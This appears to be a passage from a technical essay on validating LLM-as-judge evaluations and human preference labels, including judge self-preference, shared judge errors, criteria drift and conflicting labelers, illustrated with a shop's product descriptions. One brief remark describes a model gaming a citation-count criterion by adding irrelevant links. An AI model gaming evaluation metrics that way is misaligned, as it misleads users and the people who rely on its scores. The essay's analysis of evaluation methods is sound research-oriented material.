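HealthBench, the subjective test, has 48,562 criteria for answers to medical questions, including some about tone. No program can check these, so Pombal and colleagues used the majority verdict of five model judges, each from a different model family, as the reference. They compared each judge's total scores with the reference scores, after correcting for how lenient the judge was overall. Gemma 3 4B overrated itself by almost 11 points out of 100, and GPT-5 by between 4 and 5, which could change the order of leading models. Self-preference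 wasn't universal, since five of the 12 judges underrated themselves.

The HealthBench numbers are an example of the circularity problem because they measure how far one model departs from a panel of other models. If GPT-5 scored some of its own answers higher than the panel did because its medical judgments were more accurate, the method would count that as bias. Five of the judges were also on the panel, which should make their bias look smaller. The programming results are more convincing because a program supplied the correct verdicts.

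Criteria about communication and emergency referrals were more prone to self-preference than those about accuracy, and criteria that describe a fault were more prone to it than those that describe a merit. An axis such as "Warmth" is therefore probably riskier for the shop than "States the capacity in liters". On IFEval, self-preference was also much stronger when a judge chose between two outputs than when it checked one output against a list.

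If one model writes all of the shop's descriptions, a uniform bonus from the judge won't change their ranking. The bonus becomes a problem when the dataset mixes descriptions by several models, or by models and people. If the judge overrates its own model family on every axis, each axis then partly measures who wrote the text. If people also prefer that family's descriptions, selection will keep all of those axes.

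### Verdicts that depend on the criterion's wording

A judge may also respond to a criterion's wording instead of checking the output. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues, 2026) trained a small classifier to predict a judge's verdicts from the text of the criterion, without seeing the output. The classifier did better than chance on medical criteria and on criteria for research reports, and some of its scores exceeded 0.8, where guessing gives about 0.5.

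Predictable verdicts don't prove that the judge is biased, because some criteria are harder to meet than others. Anyone could guess that more descriptions will pass "Mentions the product's name" than "Compares the product with two competitors", and a perfect judge's verdicts would be just as predictable.

Bagaria and colleagues therefore ran two further experiments, in which they changed either the answer or the criterion and kept everything else the same:

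- *Changing the answer.* A language model wrote one answer that met a criterion and one that broke it. The judge's verdict changed as it should have in 37.7% of 493 cases.
- *Changing the criterion.* A language model reversed the meaning of the criterion, and the judge scored the same answer again. The verdict changed in 16.8% of cases for answers by one model and 32.2% for answers by another.

A judge that read both texts carefully would have changed its verdict nearly every time. However, the judge was Qwen2.5-7B, a small, old model, and another small model wrote the altered answers and criteria. The researchers checked these for quality, but some of the changes probably didn't reverse the meaning cleanly. The failure rates would probably be much lower with a current judge.

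Other evidence shows that judges don't generally ignore their criteria. In Kawabata and Sugawara's experiments, poor rubrics lowered accuracy by about 11 points, which could happen only if the judges were following them. The shop can test its own judge by having it score 20 descriptions for concreteness, then score them again with the axis's poles swapped, so that general praise gets a 5. If the scores don't reverse, the judge isn't applying the axis as written.

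### Mistakes that judges share

The usual safeguard against one model's peculiarities is to add a second judge from another company. *VibeCheck* requires two judges to agree before it keeps an axis. A second judge helps only to the extent that it makes different mistakes from the first.

*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* compares four recent judges with human labels on 5,003 pairs of a text and a criterion. Three are language models: GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. The fourth, Jev, is a *decision model*, which returns a probability for each permitted answer and writes no text. Because Jev works so differently, it might make different errors from the language models.

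The table shows agreement on the seven datasets with ordered levels, such as scores from 1 to 5. The measure is a version of kappa that treats near misses as partial agreement.

| Texts | Judges with each other | Judges with human labels | One human rater with the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Essays by learners of English | 0.38 | 0.18 | 0.50 |
| Single turns in a dialogue | 0.57 | 0.39 | 0.36 |
| Whole dialogues | 0.61 | 0.35 | 0.29 |
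| Assistant replies | 0.66 | 0.31 | not available |
| Long answers to questions | 0.70 | 0.46 | 0.39 |
| Replies about a given topic | 0.65 | 0.53 | 0.46 |
| Replies in a given persona | 0.61 | 0.50 | 0.52 |

On every dataset, the judges agree more with each other than with people. Some of this gap must come from noise in the human labels, since random errors by raters lower the judges' agreement with people without affecting their agreement with each other. On whole dialogues, for instance, human raters agree with each other even less than they do with the judges.

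In a better test, the study took the 12 labels in each dataset that Jev got wrong with the most confidence and checked what the language models had answered. They gave the same wrong answer in 242 of 252 verdicts, or 96%. If their errors had been independent of Jev's, the figure would have been about 50%. (It would be that high because judges often lean in the same direction on a criterion, for example by scoring too harshly.) More expensive models from the same three companies repeated 95% of the errors. The language models also repeated 87% of the errors made by another decision model, Perplexity's Decider.

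It is less certain that all of these were errors. Human raters disagreed with each other on 62 of the 72 items that had several ratings. The label for each of those items is the average of the ratings, rounded to the nearest level, and nearly all the models gave the same answer, which differed from the label. This could reflect a taste the models share, but it could also reflect a defensible reading of an ambiguous text.

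Missing instructions are another possible cause, since the human raters had guidelines from each dataset's creators and the judges received shorter criteria. On the learners' essays, people gave one of the top two levels 36% of the time, but no version of Jev or the three language models did so more than about 4% of the time. People may have been grading relative to what learners can be expected to write. But with the same short criteria, the Decider matched the labels on those essays about as often as a human rater did (51.0% against 51.4%). So the missing guidelines can't be the whole explanation, unless the Decider had learned to grade that way in training.

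These results limit what a panel of judges can do. Pombal and colleagues found that a majority vote of judges from five model families reduced but didn't eliminate self-preference on IFEval. That makes sense because each judge favors different outputs, so the biases partly cancel. Voting doesn't remove mistakes that the judges share. If every judge scores "Thoroughness" by length, for example, their agreement will make the axis look well defined even though they are measuring length. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, no panel was clearly more accurate than its best single member.

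### When judges also supply the preferences

So far, the labels have come from people or from a program. The defense against circularity fails if a model supplies them too.

No human preferences existed for the mathematics, news summary and image caption outputs in *VibeCheck*, so Dunlap and colleagues had GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet choose the better output in each pair and removed the ties. They then tested how well the discovered axes predicted those choices.

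| Task | Models compared | Judges chose the more popular model | Axes predicted the judges' choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | GPT-4o and Llama-405b | 76% | 73% |
| News summaries | Command X and TNLG v2 | 71% | 61% |
| Image captions | GPT-4V and Gemini 1.5 Flash | 80% | 89% |

The last column measures agreement with two language models, but the paper describes some of the qualities that predicted their choices as correlated with "human preference". For summaries, as for mathematics, always guessing the more popular model would have been more accurate than using the axes.

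Captions are the exception, at nine points above that simple guess. But the prompt told the judges to consider creativity and level of detail, among other things, and the axes *VibeCheck* found for captions included detail, background, atmosphere and poetic language. These axes may largely reflect the judges' instructions. The researchers also left out the images when comparing captions, to save money. In their example, one caption places a skateboarder on a concrete ledge at a beach and the other places him in a skatepark. Nobody can tell which is right without the photograph, so a vivid detail counts the same whether or not it is true.

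The mathematics test is the most circular. GPT-4o proposed the axes, wrote one of the two solutions in each pair and was one of the two judges that chose the better one. GPT-4o-mini helped score the axes. This test therefore can't show whether GPT-4o's solutions were better, though they may well have been, since they were more concise.

Model-supplied preferences can show which properties a judge rewards, which is useful to a team about to train a model with that judge. The shop could compare two sets of axes, one that predicts the judge's overall choices and one that predicts its own team's thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Any axis with a large weight in the first set and none in the second reflects a preference that the team doesn't share with the judge.

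### What each check can detect

| Check | What it can detect | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Reverse all the labels | A proposer or judge that keeps to its usual preferences whatever the labels are | A misread axis, since choosing the worse output is enough to do well |
| Plant a known difference | Whether the proposer finds it and the judge can score it | Differences subtler than the planted one |
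| Add a proposer from another family | Differences that only one of them overlooks | Differences that both overlook |
| Add a judge from another family | Self-preference, and readings peculiar to one model | Readings and mistakes that both share |
| Collect new human labels | Axes that no longer predict what people like | Flaws that people don't notice |

Reversing the labels takes the shop almost no extra work because it already has the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The team should look at the proposed axes as well as the final accuracy, because a regression can fit reversed labels by changing the sign of every weight, and so may do just as well with an unchanged list of axes. If the proposer still writes that good descriptions are clear and engaging after the piles are swapped, the piles have little influence on the axes it proposes.

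A planted difference is most informative when it is one the team suspects the proposer would miss. To test whether its proposer can detect invented facts, the shop could take 40 accurate descriptions, change one fact in half of them, such as a flask's capacity, and label those as bad. The proposer should then name accuracy or something close to it. If it does so only when the prompt includes the manufacturer's details, the team has learned that it needs those details. If it fails even with them, the team should write that criterion by hand.

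New human labels are the only check in the table that can catch a preference shared by all the models, but labeling more descriptions from the same source may not be enough. Another 80 would again be either long and accurate or short and inaccurate, so "Thoroughness" would pass again. To get the other two combinations, the shop could write ten short, accurate descriptions and ten long ones with mistakes, and ask the team to grade them with the product details at hand. If the team prefers the accurate ones but the judge scores the long ones higher for thoroughness, the axis is measuring the wrong thing.

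The team could also score some descriptions for thoroughness, using only the written definition that the judge receives. Comparing their scores with the judge's scores would test how the judge interprets the axis, apart from anyone's overall preference. If people give low scores to long descriptions that leave out the capacity and the judge doesn't, the team can replace the axis with a more explicit criterion, such as "States the capacity, material and cleaning instructions given by the manufacturer".

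## Whether the human labels express the quality wanted

New human labels can expose a preference that all the judges share, but only if the graders' opinions are a good guide to what the shop needs. A thumbs-up is one person's quick opinion, usually given before anyone has bought the flask.

### Two ways an axis can go wrong

An axis can misdescribe the labels, as "Thoroughness" did when the judge scored it by length. The checks in the previous section can find such mistakes.

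An axis can also describe the labels correctly even though the labels are a poor guide to the quality wanted. "Avoidance of weaknesses" would be such an axis if the team likes product descriptions that don't mention drawbacks but the shop wants fewer returns.

Imagine that the shop later learns which of 100 descriptions informed buyers well. The team disliked 50 of them, all for good reason. It liked the other 50, but 20 of those hide a drawback that led to returns. Here are two possible measures:

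| Measure | Agrees with the thumbs | Agrees with what the shop wants |
|---|---|---|
| Passes all 50 liked descriptions | 100% | 80% |
| Passes only the 30 that hide nothing | 80% | 100% |

A team that selects the measure with the higher correlation to the thumbs ratings will choose the first. Held-out ratings won't reveal the problem, because the same people made the same mistake when grading those descriptions. The second measure could agree more with the ratings only by passing descriptions that hide a drawback. To detect this failure, the shop needs evidence from outside the labels, such as returns or complaints.

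### Citations that support nothing

In *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) found a fairly clear case of a gap between what human labels express and the quality wanted. Over seven weeks, they collected about 12,650 votes from people who had asked a question and compared two answers from models that could search the web. For about 800 conversations, a language model also checked whether each cited page supported the claim attached to it.

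The researchers then estimated how features of an answer related to its chance of winning. The coefficient was 0.285 for citations that supported their claims and 0.273 for irrelevant ones. If the features were standardized, as is usual, an answer with one standard deviation more of either kind of citation would win about 57% of the time against an otherwise equal answer.

A proposer that read these votes could correctly report that users like answers with more citations. But a model trained on the criterion "cites many sources" could raise its score by adding links unrelated to its claims. Presumably nobody wants irrelevant links, so the votes and the target quality must differ here. The finding is only a correlation, though, so answers with many irrelevant citations may have won for other reasons.

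In *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), evaluators likewise tended to favor dense answers with many references, whether or not the references were credible. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026), however, analyzes two other datasets, ResearchQA and SciArena, in which people preferred more diverse citations but fewer in total. On ResearchQA, they also penalized answers whose citations didn't match the reference list. Readers can see such a mismatch on the page, but they have to open a linked article to find out that it's irrelevant. Similarly, graders at the shop need the manufacturer's details in front of them to catch errors that aren't visible in the answer itself.

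### What Arena users like

Most traits that people reward are harder to classify than irrelevant links. Dunlap and colleagues found that Chatbot Arena users tended to prefer answers with humor, bold or italic text, and less comment on ethics. Llama-3-70b had all three traits. The researchers believe this helps explain why users rated it about as highly as GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, which did better on conventional benchmarks.

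*Feedback Forensics* (Findeis, Kaufmann et al., 2025) tested a ready-made list of traits on 10,000 Arena conversations from mid-2024. Gemini 2.5 Flash judged which answer in each pair had more of a trait. The paper defines a trait's *strength* as Cohen's kappa between these judgments and the users' votes, multiplied by the share of pairs in which the trait distinguished the answers. Strength runs from −1 to 1.

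| The answer ... | Strength |
|---|---|
| has more structured formatting | 0.17 |
| is more verbose | 0.16 |
| is more factually correct | 0.11 |
| makes more confident statements | 0.10 |
| acknowledges its limits or uncertainty more | −0.05 |
| is more concise | −0.09 |

Formatting and length predicted the votes better than factual correctness did. This may be partly because Gemini detects formatting easily but often fails to identify the correct answer, and those errors would make correctness appear less predictive than it is.

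These results can be read as showing what quality means to users, since the person who asked the question is the best authority on whether an answer helped. Bold text makes an answer easier to scan, and unrequested moral advice can be irritating. In Dunlap and colleagues' data, humor and emotional expression were associated with winning on writing prompts and with losing on science and coding prompts, where logical rigor mattered most. If jokes simply charmed people into voting for an answer, they should have helped on both.

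The other reading is that these preferences are biases to correct. Arena users vote before they have relied on the answer, and formatting or confidence can make a wrong answer look well researched. In *Inverse Constitutional AI*, Findeis and colleagues tested the principle of selecting the response that "is overly lengthy and lacks brevity". It matched 57.1% of the Arena choices to which it applied, although its wording describes a fault. (The model applying it may simply have picked the longer answer.)

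Different traits need different evidence to separate the two readings:

- *Formatting.* Give people the same answer with and without bold text, and test how quickly they find the main point. If bold text helps, it is part of the quality. If it only raises the rating, it is decoration.
- *Length and confidence.* Let people vote, show them which claims are false, and let them vote again. A preference that disappears was probably based on a false impression.
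- *Humor.* Let people use each version for several weeks. A joke that wins a single comparison may become tiresome in every answer.
- *Comments on ethics.* Separate harmless requests from harmful ones. If users dislike moral advice about a harmless request, that is a reasonable complaint about quality.

Evidence about users can't settle the question for harmful requests, because the people who might be hurt don't vote. The unsafe answers that won on LMArena show that some of the preference for less commentary on ethics may come from such requests. So the first reading could be right about bold text and the second about refusals.

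It matters which reading is right, because developers can give a model the traits that win votes. In *Feedback Forensics*, Findeis and colleagues compared two versions of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick from April 2025, an experimental one on Chatbot Arena and the public release. The Arena version was more verbose (strength 0.97), used more bold and italic text (0.96) and was more enthusiastic (0.95). The comparison doesn't show why Meta gave the Arena version these traits.

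### Criteria that change during grading

The labels may also express a standard that the grader no longer holds. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) observed this in *Who Validates the Validators?* with EvalGen, a tool they built for evaluating a prompt's outputs. GPT-4 suggests criteria, and the user can edit them and grades some outputs with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. EvalGen writes several possible checks for each criterion, as code or as instructions for a judge, and selects those that best match the grades.

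Nine practitioners who had deployed language models tried the tool on a supplied task, extracting named entities (such as people and companies) from 100 tweets. Five wanted to add criteria when they saw new kinds of bad output, and the same five reinterpreted criteria they already had. Two participants, for example, began by rejecting any output that included anything but proper nouns, then decided that it was enough if *most* of the entities were proper nouns. Another wasn't sure whether a model could list "Nike" when the tweet said "#Nike", and said, "I think it's hard to know until you see it." One participant marked outputs as bad only to stay consistent with earlier grades.

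Shankar and colleagues call this *criteria drift*. People need criteria to grade outputs, but they work out their criteria by grading. The argument that some criteria can't be fixed in advance goes roughly like this:

1. A criterion has to settle the cases that actually come up.
2. Which cases come up depends on what the model writes, and nobody can list that beforehand.
3. Some criteria therefore become definite only once people have seen outputs.
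4. A new model or prompt produces new cases, so the criteria may never be final.

Nobody at the shop would think to forbid the claim that a flask survives a fall from a cliff until a model had made it. Shankar and colleagues compare this to grading, where teachers often revise a rubric when they notice a common error and then regrade earlier work.

The study was small, and most participants had little reason to have opinions about hashtags beforehand, because they worked on the supplied task instead of one of their own. The shop's team probably has firmer views about flasks. Some of the drift looks more like participants noticing an ambiguity than changing their minds. Either way, the early and late thumbs follow different rules, and a proposer that reads them all together gets a mix of both.

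### Keeping scores comparable

One objection to changing the criteria is that it makes scores incomparable. If the shop revises its standard in May, its March and June scores measure different things.

When criteria change, teams usually number each version and regrade old outputs under the new one. Suppose 70% of the copywriting model's March descriptions passed version 1, which required the manufacturer's details to support every claim. Version 2 requires this only for claims about performance and safety, and 85% of the June descriptions pass it. The pass rate appears to have risen 15 points, but when the team regrades the March descriptions under version 2, 82% pass. The model therefore improved by only 3 points, and the other 12 came from the new criterion.

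Changes to a judge's instructions need version numbers too. *Who Drifted* (2026) simulates an unannounced change by giving the same judge a stricter prompt, which requires the lower score whenever the choice between two adjacent scores is unclear. Such a change can lower scores just as switching to a harsher judge does.

Regrading takes little effort when a judge does it but is slow when people do. It also lets a team choose whichever version makes its new model look best, so the team should settle on a version before comparing models. If the team's standard has changed, it should regrade the early descriptions by hand and run the proposer again, because the existing axes reflect the old standard.

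### Later evidence on drift

*Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (Zhang, Wang and Chen, 2025) measured how much people's grades change over time, which *Who Validates the Validators?* did not. In the study, 63 researchers at Duke University rated research ideas twice, typically about three weeks apart. Each time, a researcher rated six AI-generated ideas and one written by a person. The human-written idea was the same both times, though the researchers didn't know it would be repeated.

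Ratings of the repeated idea were only moderately consistent. A change of less than about 4.4 points in one person's rating, on the 0–10 scale, could be noise. The average rating rose by 0.44 points, with a 95% interval from −0.12 to 1.01. The weights that people gave to eight dimensions, such as originality and clarity, didn't change significantly.

Between the two occasions, Zhang and colleagues fitted a language-model evaluator to the first ratings and used it to choose the second set of AI ideas, which scored 0.29 points higher than the first set. After they subtracted each person's change in rating for the repeated idea, the difference was −0.16 (−0.77 to 0.45). They conclude that the gain disappeared once they accounted for drift. But neither the drift nor the corrected difference was clearly different from zero, so a more cautious conclusion is that a gain this small can't be distinguished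 from a change in standards.

The stable weights suggest that people apply a given set of dimensions fairly consistently. This result doesn't contradict the EvalGen findings, because Zhang and colleagues supplied the dimensions and participants couldn't add new ones. *Who's Keeping Score?* (2026), which presents the scoring tool Attune, accepts those findings and derives criteria from outputs people have scored.

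The shop could easily check whether the team's standards have changed by mixing ten previously graded descriptions, unmarked, into every grading session. If those descriptions get far fewer thumbs-up than they did before, the standards have probably become stricter.

### When people want opposite things

If people have opposite preferences on an axis, combining their labels can hide it completely. Suppose the thumbs-up and thumbs-down labels come from the shop's marketing and customer service departments, each of which liked 50 descriptions and disliked 50. Marketing prefers descriptions that leave out drawbacks, while customer service prefers those that mention them.

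| "Mentions a drawback" is true of | Liked | Disliked | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marketing's descriptions | 10 of 50 | 40 of 50 | −0.60 |
| Customer service's descriptions | 40 of 50 | 10 of 50 | +0.60 |
| All descriptions | 50 of 100 | 50 of 100 | 0 |

Both departments care a great deal about whether an output mentions drawbacks, but the pooled data shows no preference either way. Collecting more labels in the same proportions wouldn't help. If marketing had supplied three quarters of the labels, the pooled difference would be −0.30, and the resulting criterion would penalize mentioning drawbacks only because marketing supplied more labels. The shop can avoid this by recording who gave each thumbs-up or thumbs-down and analyzing the departments separately. Xu and colleagues' method of multiplying each feature by a covariate would also work, with the department as the covariate.

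Combining datasets can also hide differences in preference. In *Inverse Constitutional AI*, Findeis and colleagues tested the principle of selecting the response that emphasizes neutrality over providing information. Where the principle applied, it matched 40.8% of choices in Arena and 58.0% in PRISM. Pooling the two datasets would give about 56%, which hides the Arena users' opposite preference. But PRISM's conversations are about values and controversial topics, so the difference may come from the questions rather than the people.

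The principles that Findeis and colleagues derived for two groups of PRISM annotators have a similar problem. For the group that favored Mistral-7b, they used only pairs in which that model had won. If Mistral-7b's answers are usually shorter, the principle "prefer the concise answer" will reproduce those choices whoever made them. Pairs in which the same group rejected Mistral-7b would be a better test of whether its members like concise answers. In a smaller experiment with two Arena users, principles derived from one user's choices didn't work well for the other's. However, the researchers picked those users because they differed, and had only 9 choices from one and 12 from the other.

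Experts and non-experts seem to differ more in degree than in direction. In the MultiPref dataset, two experts, two non-experts and GPT-4 Turbo judged each of about 10,000 pairs. *Feedback Forensics*, by Findeis and colleagues, reports that the preference for verbosity had a strength of 0.30 and 0.32 in the two sets of expert labels, 0.37 in both non-expert sets and 0.38 for GPT-4 Turbo. On the five traits that varied most between annotators, the experts' figures were about 6% to 16% closer to zero than the non-experts'. Findeis and colleagues suggest that non-experts and models may follow simpler rules. Experts may also pay more attention to content, but more random variation in their labels would produce the same pattern.

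Evidence that experts look for something different is weaker. In *Skill-Augmented AI Agents for Medical Research Analysis*, Yao, Sun and colleagues (2026) gave models a package of research instructions and had experts and non-experts rate the resulting plans for a cancer study. With one model, Kimi K2.6, the package raised non-experts' quality ratings by 1.68 points on a 7-point scale but didn't raise experts' ratings. The package may have improved the plans' presentation but not their science. However, the comparison involves only three outputs, and the two experts' scores agreed no more than expected by chance. The researchers also work for the company whose package they tested.

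### Reward, ignore or penalize

Once the shop knows which axes predict its thumbs, someone has to decide what to do with each one. The decisions might look like this:

| Liked descriptions tend to ... | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| name concrete uses | Reward, if the product details support them | Buyers can tell whether the product suits them |
| be longer | Ignore | Extra words are useful only if they inform |
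| leave out drawbacks | Penalize | Buyers return products that disappoint them |

Deleting an axis doesn't remove its influence if another axis tracks it. If the shop drops "Length" but keeps a "Thoroughness" axis that tracks it, longer descriptions will still score higher. It is better to include length when estimating the other weights, then leave it out when scoring new descriptions. That wouldn't work with the regression in *AutoMetrics*, where each weight depends only on how one measure varies with the labels. The shop would first have to subtract whatever length can predict from the thumbs and from every score.

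To penalize an axis, the shop can give it a negative weight or correct the labels, as Movva, Milli and colleagues did when they switched the winners in pairs where a refusal had lost. Correcting the labels keeps later measures from learning the same preference, but it also overrules the labelers, so the shop should keep the original labels and record why it changed them.

The people who graded the descriptions shouldn't necessarily make these decisions alone. Marketing may be right that mentioning drawbacks reduces sales, and customer service may be right that hiding them increases returns. The shop can measure both effects from sales and returns data, but it still has to decide how many sales it would give up to avoid misleading a buyer.
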